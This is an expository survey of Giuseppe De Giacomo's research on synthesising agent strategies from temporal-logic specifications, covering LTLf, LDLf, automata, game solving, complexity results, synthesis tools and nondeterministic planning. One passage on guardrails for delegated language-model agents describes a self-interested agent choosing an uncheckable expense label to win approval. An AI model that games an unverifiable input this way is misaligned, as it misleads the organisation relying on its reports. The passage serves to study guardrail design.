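# Giuseppe De Giacomo's work on synthesis and planning from temporal-logic goals

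## Why does De Giacomo want agents that provably meet a specification?

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program from a specification, a logical statement of what the program must achieve, so that the program succeeds whatever its surroundings do. Giuseppe De Giacomo, a professor of computer science at Oxford and previously at Sapienza University of Rome, works on bringing synthesis into artificial intelligence from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In artificial intelligence, the program is the behaviour of an agent such as a robot. According to the University of Oxford's *Giuseppe De Giacomo* page, he held an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council from 2019 to 2025 for WhiteMech (White-box Self-Programming Mechanisms). Most of his public statements about why such agents are worth building come from that project.

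### The argument for self-programming agents

De Giacomo had already outlined the argument in a lecture on 4 June 2019. In its abstract, CiTIUS's *WhiteMech*, he noted that sensing and actuation had advanced a great deal, while the core logic of robots, self-driving cars and factory systems still consisted mainly of hard-wired rules. He counted learned rules as hard-wired, along with those that engineers write.

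Fixed rules don't cover events that nobody foresaw. In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an undated article about the finished project from the European Commission's research-results service, De Giacomo says that in many applications it is "simply too costly and error-prone" to have software engineers list every adaptation a machine may need. He thinks a complete list is infeasible where people or the physical world can do widely unexpected things. His slides for a July 2021 workshop, *Reactive Synthesis, Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Linear Temporal Logic*, give some examples. A spacecraft is too far away to wait for instructions. In a factory that manufactures to order, the products aren't known in advance, and each one may differ from the last.

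If the designer cannot supply the response, the machine has to compute it. The project's final report, CORDIS's *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, covering May 2024 to April 2025, defines self-programmability as the ability to produce a new plan or strategy for a goal every time conditions change. To do this, the machine needs a model of the world that describes which actions are possible and what they bring about. The report therefore describes planning as "program-synthesis under assumptions", where the assumptions are the model.

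A machine that writes its own behaviour is also more dangerous than one that follows a list. The 2019 abstract mentions "significant risks" and the need to balance power with trust; the final report and WhiteMech's undated mission statement replace "trust" with "safety". None of these texts lists the risks. The CORDIS article comes closest, describing De Giacomo's concern with safety-critical systems, whose decisions may have serious consequences for safety or security.

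His remedy is the "white box" of the project's name, a machine whose behaviour should be at every moment "fully analyzable and comprehensible in human terms", with people overseeing it. When an exceptional circumstance arises, the machine should compute its reaction "with formal guarantees of correctness". Comprehensibility and correctness are separate achievements, since a strategy with a million entries can provably meet its specification and still be unreadable. Most of the mathematics in De Giacomo's papers is about proving correctness. A person can more realistically inspect the specification and the model than the strategy.

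Generative AI is the obvious alternative, since a learned system also spares engineers the listing. In the CORDIS article, De Giacomo objects that its "black-box nature" holds back adoption in safety-critical systems, because nobody yet knows exactly how and why such a system reaches its decisions, or whether they are right for the task. He would still use it, though. The article mentions, as a direction for further research, using generative AI to build the mathematical model of a space such as a room, and then using WhiteMech's techniques to carry out tasks there. The proof would then cover the step from model to behaviour, but somebody would still have to establish that the model fits the room.

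He had paired learning with logic before. The 2021 slides describe a "restraining bolt", a temporal-logic rule that an authority attaches to a robot that learns from rewards. In one example, the robot serves guests at a party, and the bolt rewards it for giving everyone exactly one drink and one snack and for serving no alcohol to minors. These rewards encourage the robot to follow the rule, but they don't prove that it will.

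By April 2026 these agents were often language models. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) consider organisations that delegate decisions in a business process to such agents, which they cannot fully control. They use the specification to define a guardrail, which is the set of strategies that respect the process and serve the agent's goal. The agent picks its own strategy from this set. Their example is an expense claim in which a traveller labels the trip as customer-facing or internal, and the process has no way to check the label. A traveller with good paperwork who wants the money does best to choose "customer-facing", because the handler of those claims aims to approve well-documented ones, while the manager who decides on internal claims is free to refuse. A flow chart of the process shows both routes but not which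 one a self-interested agent will take.

### Checking a program and synthesising one

In verification, an engineer writes a program and states a property, and a tool checks whether every run of the program has the property. If the check fails, the engineer repairs the program and tries again. Synthesis starts from the property alone and either returns a program that is correct by construction or reports that no program has the property. This difference matters for a machine in the field, where no engineer is at hand to make repairs, so De Giacomo wants synthesis to run "while the system is in operation". The synopsis of his 2026–27 Oxford course, *Foundations of Self-Programming Agents*, describes the product as a program "guaranteed to fulfill the specification". The guarantee covers only what the specification states, so the program may ignore anything important that the specification leaves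 out.

### Traces, strategies and LTLf

To prove anything about behaviour one needs an exact notion of behaviour. A trace is a sequence of steps, each of which records which propositions are true at that moment. Take a courier robot with two propositions under its own control, *knock* and *deliver*, and one that belongs to the environment, *open*, for the door. Here is a trace of three steps:

- Step 0: *knock* is true.
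- Step 1: *knock* and *open* are true.
- Step 2: *deliver* and *open* are true.

A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next move for every history. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, write it as a function σ : (2^X)* → 2^Y, where X is the set of propositions that the environment controls and Y the set that the agent controls. The function takes the sequence of the environment's moves so far and returns the set of propositions in Y that the agent makes true next. The agent moves first in each step, so its opening move is σ applied to the empty sequence. For example, the strategy "Knock until the door has opened, then deliver" produces the trace above if the door opens at step 1.

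Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a language for stating which traces count as success. It has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus operators about time.

| Operator | True at a step when | Example on the courier's trace |
|---|---|---|
| next (○) | there is a following step, and the formula is true there | "next *open*" is true at step 0 |
| weak next (●) | the formula is true at the following step, or there is no following step | "weak next *knock*" is true at step 2 |
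| eventually (◇) | the formula is true now or at some later step | "eventually *deliver*" is true at step 0 |
| always (□) | the formula is true now and at every later step | "always not (*knock* and *deliver*)" is true at step 0 |
| until (U) | the second formula is true now or later, and the first is true at every step before that | "*knock* until *open*" is true at step 0 |

The two versions of "next" differ only at the last step, where "next" is always false and "weak next" is always true. A designer who wants to say that the door, once open, stays open might easily write "always (if *open* then next *open*)". On the courier's trace the door is open at step 2 and no step follows, so the formula is false. The only finite traces that satisfy it are those in which the door never opens. Replacing "next" with "weak next" gives the formula the meaning the designer intended. Infinite traces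 have no last step, so the two operators coincide there and the original logic, LTL, needs only one.

An agent cannot guarantee some formulas even though a trace satisfies them. Suppose the courier must eventually deliver, and may do so only at a step right after one with the door open. The trace above satisfies this specification, but no strategy guarantees it, because the environment may keep the door shut forever. The specification is therefore satisfiable but not realizable. The robot can guarantee delivery only if it may assume something about the door, and the model of the world provides such assumptions.

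### A constraint that needs LDLf

LTLf cannot express every rule one might want to give a robot. For example, a maintenance procedure might require a robot to check its battery at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but let it do anything at the steps between. No LTLf formula expresses this rule, because LTLf cannot distinguish even positions from odd ones. The formula "*check* now, and always (if *check* then, two steps later, *check* again)", with weak next to handle the end of the trace, is too strict, because a robot that makes one extra check at step 1 would also have to check at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

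Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) can express the battery rule. De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, introduced it in their 2013 paper *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LDLf adds regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence (;), choice (+) and repetition (*). The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the pattern ρ and ends at a step where φ is true. The formula [ρ]φ means that every matching stretch ends at such a step. The battery rule becomes [(true; true)*] *check*, which means that *check* must be true now and at every second step after that.

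The new logic can express everything in LTLf. "Next φ" is ⟨true⟩φ, "weak next φ" is [true]φ, "eventually φ" is ⟨true*⟩φ and "always φ" is [true*]φ. "Until" also needs the test φ?, which checks whether φ holds without moving forward, so "φ until ψ" is ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩ψ.

Regular expressions can express everything LDLf can, but De Giacomo and Vardi consider them a poor language for stating goals because they lack a direct way to write "not" and "and". If those operators are added, deciding whether any trace fits a pattern takes time that no fixed-height tower of exponentials can bound. In LDLf the same question is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can answer it with memory polynomial in the size of the formula. The question is also PSPACE-complete for LTLf, even though LDLf is more expressive.

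### Automata that read traces

To compute with a formula, synthesis turns it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has an alphabet (here, the possible contents of a step), a set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and step. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step.

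The DFA for "eventually *p*" has two states: "waiting", where it starts, and "done", which is accepting. It stays in "waiting" as long as *p* is false and moves to "done" at the first step in which *p* is true. It then stays in "done" whatever happens later, because *p* has already occurred.

A nondeterministic finite automaton, or NFA, may have several possible next states for the same step, and accepts if at least one path through them ends in an accepting state. It can therefore be smaller than the equivalent DFA. For "*p* is true at the second-to-last step", an NFA needs three states. At any step where *p* is true, it can either stay in its first state or move to a second, from which exactly one more step leads to the accepting state. A DFA has only one possible next state, so its current state has to record the value of *p* in the last two steps, which takes four states. For the tenth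 step from the end, the NFA needs 11 states and the DFA needs 1,024. An agent in the middle of a task can't tell which of the NFA's paths will end in an accepting state, so the synthesis method needs the DFA despite its size.

### From endless plans to tasks that end

Before turning to finite traces, De Giacomo and Vardi worked with executions that go on for ever, in *Automata-Theoretic Approach to Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (2000), a paper from the 1999 European Conference on Planning. Planners at the time mostly sought a sequence of actions that reaches a desired state. The paper instead allowed temporally extended goals, which concern the whole course of events, such as leaving certain things undisturbed along the way. It expressed the goal as a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence if reading it takes the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often.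 The algorithm combines this automaton with a graph of the world's states and searches for a path to an accepting state that lies on a cycle. The resulting plan is a finite run-up followed by a loop. Each action had one definite result, so the planner's uncertainty concerned only the initial state and what it could observe. De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that this made their problem simpler than synthesis in general.

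Between the 1999 and 2013 papers, it became more common for researchers in planning and business-process modelling to use LTL formulas for plans that end, with little discussion of how this affected the formulas' meaning. In the 2013 paper, De Giacomo and Vardi showed that the meaning changes considerably. "Always eventually *q*" and "eventually always *q*" are different properties of an infinite trace, and the 1999 paper had drawn a separate automaton for each. On a finite trace, both mean "*q* is true at the last step". The first requires *q* to hold now or later at every step, so *q* must hold at the last one. The second requires *q* to hold from some step to the end, which includes the last step. If *q* holds at the last step, both formulas are satisfied.

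De Giacomo prefers traces that end because the agent does its own reasoning. The final WhiteMech report describes an agent that reasons on its model, synthesises a program, executes it, and is then ready for the next task. If its task never ended, the agent would reason only once and execute the result for ever. That is sensible when a designer does the reasoning beforehand, as in formal methods, but De Giacomo asked in the 2021 slides why the agent itself should then have a model at all. His point applies only to the agent's tasks, and the world may continue after they end.

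In March 2026, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues studied what happens when an agent receives a new goal while still pursuing an old one. The agent must satisfy the old goal counting from the beginning and the new goal counting from the moment it arrives. The state that the old goal's deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has reached contains everything relevant about the past, so the agent can continue that DFA from there, run it alongside a fresh DFA for the new goal, and look for a strategy that satisfies both goals. If there is none, the goals conflict, and the method detects this but does not decide which goal to drop.

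Finite traces also have a computational advantage. Synthesis has to convert a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one, and good algorithms for this step are notoriously hard to find for automata on infinite traces. For automata on finite traces, a standard textbook construction is enough. The 2013 paper named synthesis as future work because determinisation becomes "doable in practice" once traces are finite. Two years later, De Giacomo and Vardi gave the method in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*. In *From Infinite to Finite Traces and Back*, an invited talk of November 2024, De Giacomo credited the simpler determinisation with "unprecedented computational effectiveness and scalability" and presented extensions that bring the advantage back to infinite traces with the full expressive power of LTL.

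## How does the 2015 method turn a formula into a guaranteed strategy?

De Giacomo and Vardi start from an LTLf or LDLf formula φ over the environment's propositions X and the agent's propositions Y, and look for a strategy that makes φ true whatever the environment does. The environment could keep moving forever, so the agent decides when the trace ends. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo and colleagues therefore call a strategy winning if every infinite play that follows it has a finite prefix satisfying φ.

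Take a robot in front of a door. At each step the robot may push (*push*, in Y) and the environment may jam the door (*jam*, in X). The door opens if the robot pushes at a step without a jam, so the goal is "eventually (*push* and not *jam*)". No strategy guarantees this, because the environment can jam the door at every step. Suppose, however, that the designer knows the door never jams twice in a row. The designer can write this down as an assumption and ask for a strategy that satisfies "assumption implies goal":

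□(*jam* → ●¬*jam*) → ◇(*push* ∧ ¬*jam*)

The weak next (●) is important here because, with the ordinary next, a jam at the last step would make the assumption false and the implication true. The robot could then satisfy the specification by stopping after a single jam.

### From the formula to a deterministic automaton

The method first turns the formula into an NFA. Each state of this NFA is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, and the empty set means that none remain. De Giacomo and Vardi give a rule for each operator that determines what remains after one more step. For example, the rule for "eventually ψ" lets the NFA either start on ψ at the current step or keep "eventually ψ" for the next one. This choice makes the NFA nondeterministic. A formula with n subformulas has 2^n sets of subformulas, so the NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula.

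To apply the rules to the door, one first rewrites the implication so that "not" stands only in front of propositions. The result is "eventually (*jam* and next *jam*), or eventually (*push* and not *jam*)". After one step, the NFA may hold any one of these obligations:

- D: two jams in a row must still occur.
- P: a push without a jam must still occur.
- J: the next step must have a jam. The NFA can hold this obligation only right after a jam.

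The NFA accepts once it has met its obligation and reached the empty set.

The subset construction, which Michael Rabin and Dana Scott published in 1959, then replaces the NFA with a DFA that follows all the guesses at once. Each DFA state is the set of NFA states that the trace so far could have led to, and it is accepting if at least one of those NFA states is accepting. After a step with neither a push nor a jam, the door's DFA is in {D, P}. After a first jam, it is in {D, P, J}. An NFA with m states has 2^m subsets, so this step can make the automaton exponentially larger again. A formula with five subformulas has 32 possible sets of obligations, each a possible NFA state, so the DFA can have up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, states.

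The door needs far fewer. The initial state behaves exactly like {D, P}, and all the accepting states behave alike, so three states are enough:

- q0: the trace is about to start, or the last step had no jam.
- q1: the last step had a jam.
- q2: the formula is true (accepting).

| From | push, no jam | push, jam | no push, no jam | no push, jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q2 | q1 | q0 | q1 |
| q1 | q2 | q2 | q0 | q2 |
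| q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 |

### Solving the game

De Giacomo and Vardi now treat the DFA as a game between the agent and the environment. In each round the agent sets the propositions in Y, the environment sets those in X, and the DFA moves to its next state. The agent wins by reaching an accepting state.

The algorithm works backwards from the accepting states. Its basic operation is the controllable preimage of a set of states E, which contains every state from which the agent can force the next state to be in E:

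PreC(E) = {s : there is a Y such that, for every X, δ(s, (X, Y)) is in E}

Here δ is the DFA's transition function. The same Y has to work for every X. Starting with the accepting states F, the algorithm builds a growing series of sets:

- Win0 = F
- Win(i+1) = Win(i) ∪ PreC(Win(i))

Win(i) contains the states from which the agent can win in at most i steps. The sets must stop growing after at most as many rounds as the DFA has states. De Giacomo and Vardi state that this stage takes time linear in the number of states. The specification is realizable exactly when the initial state is in the final set, Win.

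For the door, Win0 is {q2}. From q1, pushing leads to q2 whether or not the door jams, so Win1 is {q1, q2}. Win1 does not include q0, because a jam takes the robot from q0 to q1, which is not in Win0. Pushing from q0 leads into Win1 whether or not the door jams, so Win2 contains all three states and the specification is realizable.

Without the assumption, the DFA has only the states "waiting" and "done". If the robot pushes in "waiting" and the door jams, the DFA stays in "waiting". Win therefore never grows beyond {"done"}, and the algorithm reports that the goal is unrealizable.

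The agent chooses its moves by looking up the round in which its current state was added to the winning sets. If the state is in Win(i+1) but not in Win(i), the agent may choose any Y that leads into Win(i) for every X. Each step brings it at least one round closer to Win0, so it must reach an accepting state. The door robot has to push in both q0 and q1, and it wins within two steps.

Staying among winning states is not enough for the agent. Favorito and Zhu (2023) point out in *LydiaSyft*, which describes a synthesis tool, that a move could then lead from a state back to itself. In q0, for example, not pushing leads to q0 or q1, both winning states. A robot that accepted this move could stand idle forever in front of a door that never jams.

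A negative answer is equally reliable. Outside Win, the environment can respond to every choice of Y with some X that keeps the play outside Win, so it can prevent acceptance forever. *Finite LTL Synthesis as Planning* (Camacho, Baier and colleagues, 2018) presents SynKit, a tool that returns such an environment strategy as a certificate of unrealizability. For the door without the assumption, the certificate would be "always jam". A designer can check the certificate separately and see which assumption is missing.

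The door robot's guarantee depends on the assumption about jams. If at least one of the first two steps passes without a jam, the door opens. If the door jams at both, the assumption is false, so the implication is true and the robot has met its specification with the door still shut.

### Who moves first?

The 2015 paper's definition of a strategy doesn't match its algorithm. Under the definition, the agent's move at step i depends on X0, X1, …, Xi, so the agent sees the environment's current move before making its own. In the algorithm, the preimage requires the agent to fix Y before X is known, and the resulting strategy's choice of Y depends only on the DFA state.

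Some specifications are realizable under only one of these orders. One example is "always (*y* if and only if *x*)", where the agent controls *y* and the environment controls *x*. An agent that sees *x* first can copy it, which makes the formula true after one step. If the agent must choose *y* first, the environment can pick the opposite value, and after one mismatch the formula stays false however long the trace becomes. The specification is therefore realizable under the definition, but the algorithm classifies it as unrealizable.

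Either the agent or the environment can move first, as long as the definition and the algorithm use the same order. If the agent sees X before choosing Y, the preimage becomes "for every X there is a Y", and the strategy depends on the current X as well as the state. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, call the result a Moore machine if the agent moves first and a Mealy machine if the environment does. In 2018, Camacho and colleagues let the agent see the current X. In 2026, De Giacomo and colleagues had the agent move first, "as in planning", where an agent acts and then finds out what its action did. The door robot also acts first, since it learns of a jam only by pushing.

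### Is the problem really doubly exponential?

The two exponential steps and the linear one give an algorithm that runs in doubly exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi also state a matching lower bound, so the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete and no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. They support the lower bound with a single sentence mentioning a reduction from alternating Turing machines with exponential space. These machines, whose computations resemble a two-player game, can solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

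In 2016 Jorge Baier, Alberto Camacho, Christian Muise and Sheila McIlraith claimed in a research note that synthesis on finite traces is only EXPTIME-complete. This would have made it as easy, in the worst case, as planning for a simple goal in an uncertain domain. But in 2018 the same four researchers wrote in *Finite LTL Synthesis as Planning* that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete and credited De Giacomo and Vardi with the result.

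The method in their 2018 paper also takes doubly exponential time, though the second exponential is easier to miss. It skips the DFA and gives a planner the NFA, which is only exponentially larger than the formula, but the planner's running time can be exponential in the size of the NFA. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards a Unified View of AI Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, likewise found that temporal goals raise the complexity of planning to doubly exponential time. In 2026, De Giacomo and colleagues still cited 2EXPTIME-completeness, as did Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, so the EXPTIME result has evidently not held up.

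De Giacomo and colleagues consider the worst-case doubly exponential blow-up rare in practice. The survey *Linear Temporal Logic* makes a similar argument for LTL in general, and attributes the bound largely to how much a short formula can express. Some LTL formulas on infinite traces can be realized only by a system of doubly exponential size, so even writing the system down takes doubly exponential time.

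### Why finite traces are easier to determinise

Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete on both finite and infinite traces, but finite traces make determinisation simpler. After a finite trace, one only needs to know which states the NFA could be in, and the subset construction records this. On an infinite trace, a single path of the Büchi automaton has to visit accepting states infinitely often, and the subsets don't record which path led to which state.

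The formula "eventually always *q*" shows why the subset construction fails if the Büchi acceptance rule is kept. A Büchi automaton for this formula can stay in a state *a* or, when *q* is true, move to an accepting state *b*, where it can continue only as long as *q* holds. The move represents a guess that *q* will remain true forever. If *q* alternates between true and false, the automaton could be in *a* or *b* after every step with *q* true, so the set of possible states contains an accepting state infinitely often. But each path that enters *b* ends at the next step, when *q* is false. The automaton built from these sets would therefore accept the trace, even though it violates the formula.

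No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula, so synthesis needs a more complicated machine, commonly a parity automaton. This numbers its states and accepts if the highest number it visits infinitely often is even. The resulting game is also harder to solve. According to *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024), parity games can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. On finite traces, where the formula concerns only the last step, a two-state DFA is enough.

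*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) builds specifications of infinite behaviour from finite-trace formulas, so that DFAs can still be used for infinite traces. Synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf+ but is only EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL+, whose finite-trace formulas refer to the past.

### Have practical tools followed?

De Giacomo and Vardi predicted in 2015 that effective tools could be built for finite traces. They knew of virtually no such tools for infinite traces except Lily. This contrast has weakened now that infinite-trace tools such as ltlsynt and Strix exist, although *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* still described scalability as a major problem in 2024.

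The first finite-trace tool was Syft, which Shufang Zhu, Vardi and colleagues presented in *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017). Syft numbers the DFA's states in binary, so 20 propositions can represent a million states. It then computes the winning sets as Boolean formulas over these propositions, instead of going through the states one by one. It stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one proposition at each node and share repeated parts. Camacho and colleagues reported that Syft outperformed translating finite-trace problems into LTL and solving those.

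LydiaSyft combines Syft's game solver with a different way of building the DFA, which starts with small DFAs for the innermost subformulas and joins them operator by operator. Other tools work forwards from the initial state and solve the game while building the DFA, so they may never have to build all of it. De Giacomo and Vardi suggested this approach in 2015.

In August 2025, Li and colleagues presented Cosy, which combines the two approaches for specifications that join several formulas with "and". Cosy first tries each formula separately. If one is unrealizable, so is the whole specification. Otherwise, Cosy keeps only the winning part of each game and combines these smaller games step by step. Li and colleagues compared Cosy with four other tools on 3,380 problems, giving each tool one processor core, 10 GB of memory and 30 minutes per problem.

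| Tool | Approach | Solved, of 3,380 | Nim problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosy | combined | 3,149 | 39 |
| Nike | forwards | 3,000 | 11 |
| Tople | forwards | 2,883 | 4 |
| LydiaSyft | full DFA first | 2,835 | 20 |
| Lisa | full DFA first | 2,169 | 11 |

Cosy solved 93 per cent of the problems and LydiaSyft 84 per cent, which supports the prediction of practical tools. But 3,200 of the problems were randomly generated formulas, and the tools did much worse on structured games. One hundred problems were based on Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. The Nim results include only specifications that can be split at an "and", and the most that any tool solved was 39. Cosy solved only 12 of 20 problems about a single counter and 6 of 20 about two counters.

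Easy negative answers also account for much of Cosy's overall total. Cosy solved 1,590 of the 1,689 specifications that can be split, but in 1,031 of these a single formula was already unrealizable, so it didn't have to combine anything. It searched the state space of the full specification in 490 cases.

*Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ltlfsynt, which Li and colleagues did not include. De Giacomo and Vardi are among the tool's developers. It translates a formula directly into a DFA and stores the transitions in shared decision diagrams, with the next states at the ends of the branches. It solves the game on these diagrams as it builds them. Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that it outperforms existing tools on their own benchmarks. According to Alon and colleagues, it was the top-ranked LTLf synthesizer in the 2025 reactive synthesis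 competition. They have since extended it to agents that cannot observe everything the environment does.

Decision diagrams of this kind now also speed up synthesis on infinite traces. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) reports faster synthesis for syntactic obligations, a restricted class of LTL formulas that have comparatively simple deterministic Büchi automata. Extending the translation to all of LTL remains future work.

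## What changes when the agent plans in a domain with uncertain effects?

In the door example, a single formula contained both the robot's goal and what the designer knew about the door. Researchers in AI planning instead state the goal separately from the domain, a description of the world that lists the actions, when each is possible and what effects it may have. In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, an action can have several possible effects, and the agent always sees which one occurred. De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin, then a computer scientist at the University of Naples Federico II, adapted the automata method to such domains in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* (2018).

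A FOND domain has five parts:

- a set of fluents, which are propositions about the world (a state makes each of them true or false, so n fluents give 2^n states)
- a set of actions
- an initial state
- a function α, where α(s) is the set of actions possible in state s
- a relation δ, which contains (s, a, s′) if action a can lead from s to s′

At each step the agent chooses an action from α(s), and the environment then chooses one of the successors that δ allows. A strategy maps the sequence of states so far to the next action, and the agent stops when the strategy returns no action. The strategy is a strong solution if the resulting trace is finite and satisfies the goal whichever successors the environment chooses.

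### Separating the domain from the goal

One could translate the domain into an LTLf formula and give it to the 2015 method along with the goal. This shows that FOND planning takes at most doubly exponential time, but not whether the domain or the goal causes the doubly exponential growth. Which one it is matters because domains are typically large and goals small.

De Giacomo and Rubin measure a domain's size by its number of fluents, since planning languages describe actions compactly instead of listing the states. Thirty fluents give about a billion states. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of states is exponential in the number of fluents, but it may still finish on a billion states. A doubly exponential algorithm could need 2^(2^30) steps, a number with more than 300 million digits.

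### The faulty gun

De Giacomo and Rubin illustrate their method with a version of the Yale shooting problem, a standard example in AI since 1986. An agent has a gun and wants to kill a turkey. The fluents are *alive* and *working*, and both are true at the start. Shooting with a gun that seems to work either kills the turkey or leaves it alive and reveals that the gun is faulty. Shooting carefully with a gun known to be faulty repairs it and kills the turkey. Waiting changes nothing.

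The algorithm adds the domain to the 2015 method:

1. Turn the domain into a DFA that accepts exactly the domain's traces.
2. Turn the goal into a DFA, by way of an NFA, as before.
3. Form the product of the two DFAs, which runs them side by side. Its states are pairs, and a pair is accepting if the goal's DFA is.
4. Solve the DFA game on the product, as before.

The nondeterministic domain becomes a deterministic automaton in step 1 because the automaton reads each action together with its effect, and this pair determines the next state.

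For the goal "eventually not *alive*", the product looks just like the domain, and its accepting state is the one where the turkey is dead. The state where the turkey is alive and the gun is faulty joins the winning set first, because shooting there is certain to kill the turkey. The initial state, where the turkey is alive and the gun seems to work, joins next, because a shot leads either to success or to the state just added. The plan is to shoot, and to shoot once more if the turkey is still alive.

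This plan depends only on the current state. Suppose the agent must also wait at least once before the turkey dies. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, so the agent has to remember whether it has waited. The goal's DFA records this in its own state, which serves as the plan's memory.

### Why the goal needs a deterministic automaton

The 2015 method determinises the NFA because an agent can't tell which of the NFA's paths will succeed. De Giacomo and Rubin describe this as a mismatch between two kinds of nondeterminism. The NFA's nondeterminism is "angelic", since one successful path is enough, and the environment's is "devilish", since a plan has to succeed for every possible effect.

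The two conflict for the goal "eventually always not *alive*". Whenever the turkey is dead, the NFA may stay in a non-accepting state, or guess that the turkey will stay dead and move to an accepting state. If the environment made this choice in the game, it could keep the NFA in the non-accepting state forever, and the agent would appear to fail even though the turkey was dead. If the agent made the choice, it would need to know how the trace continues, which De Giacomo and Rubin call clairvoyance. The DFA avoids the guess by recording whether the turkey is dead now.

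When every action has only one possible effect, the agent can work out the whole trace in advance. The planner can then use the NFA directly, searching for a single trace that the NFA accepts.

### What a plan can cost

Finding a strong solution is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal. The problem is already EXPTIME-complete in the domain for final-state goals, such as "eventually not *alive*", so richer temporal goals don't raise the complexity in the domain.

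The plan itself can also be enormous. De Giacomo and Rubin describe a game in which the environment writes a series of words of n bits each, then a marker and one last word. The agent must accept if the last word appeared before the marker and reject otherwise. A formula whose length grows with n² can express this goal. Until the marker appears, the agent doesn't know which word it will have to look up, so it must remember the exact set of words so far. There are 2^n possible words, so there are 2^(2^n) possible sets. For four-bit words, that is 65,536 sets, and for five-bit words more than four billion. Any correct plan needs enough memory to distinguish all these sets, so a faster algorithm couldn't make the plan smaller.

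Many practical goals are far easier to plan for. For a final-state goal, the complexity is only polynomial in the size of the goal. If determinisation doesn't enlarge the goal's automaton much, the complexity is singly exponential. De Giacomo and Rubin mention the rule patterns used in declarative business-process modelling, such as "every request eventually gets a response", which have very small deterministic automata.

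Another way to avoid the second exponential is to express the goal in terms of the past. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) use a logic (PPLTL) with the operators "yesterday" and "since". One of their examples requires an agent to have paid a fare each time it boards a bus. A planner can evaluate such a formula by storing only which subformulas were true at the previous step, so the DFA is at most exponentially larger than the formula. PPLTL can express exactly what LTLf can, but the best known translations between them take triply exponential time. The saving therefore applies mainly to goals that are easy to state about the past, which include many common patterns.

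*FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach with ltlfond2fond, a tool that builds the automaton for an LTLf goal explicitly. With equivalent goals and 30 minutes per problem, the better version of the past-based tool solved 252 of 333 problems and ltlfond2fond solved 166. The results depended heavily on the goal. When a planetary rover had to complete every task on a list, the past-based tool solved 24 of 40 problems and ltlfond2fond solved 10. When any one task was enough, ltlfond2fond solved all 40 and the past-based tool solved 37. An automaton for the "every task" goal can require 2^n states for n tasks, because it has to record which tasks are done, while one for the "any one task" goal needs only two.

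De Giacomo and Rubin also point out that the product game is itself a FOND problem with a final-state goal, so existing planners can solve it. In *FONDANT*, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) present a recent planner that stores only the smallest sets of true fluents from which the agent can force success. In the planning language they use, making more fluents true never hurts the agent, so these sets represent all the others. FONDANT solved at least as many problems as leading planners in every test domain. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems but faster on large ones.

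### Fair environments

If a door may jam at every push, a robot has no strong solution for opening it. Yet pushing until the door opens seems a reasonable plan, since a real door is unlikely to jam forever. To justify such plans, De Giacomo and Rubin assume state-action fairness, which means that if the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, each possible effect occurs infinitely often. A fair solution is a strategy whose fair traces are all finite and satisfy the goal. The trace in which the robot pushes forever and the door always jams is unfair, so pushing until the door opens is a fair solution.

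The algorithm for fair solutions differs only in how it solves the game. The agent has to stay where success remains possible, and has to keep giving success a chance. The operation PreAE expresses both conditions:

PreAE(X, Y) = {s : there is an action a whose effects all lead into X, with at least one leading into Y}

Safe = νX. μY. (F ∪ PreAE(X, Y))

F is again the set of accepting states. The inner loop (μ) builds Y up from the empty set, and the outer loop (ν) cuts X down from the set of all states. For a given X, the inner loop collects the states from which helpful effects could lead to F without any effect leaving X. The result becomes the new X, and the process repeats until X stops shrinking.

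Suppose the robot can also ram the door, which either opens it or breaks it for good. The states are *open*, *shut* and *broken*, with *open* accepting. In the first round, *shut* joins Y because the door could open, but *broken* does not, so X shrinks to {*open*, *shut*}. In the second round, ramming no longer qualifies because it might lead to *broken*. Pushing still qualifies because the door either opens or stays shut. X is now stable, and the robot's strategy is to push until the door opens. If ramming were its only option, *shut* would drop out of X in the second round and there would be no fair solution.

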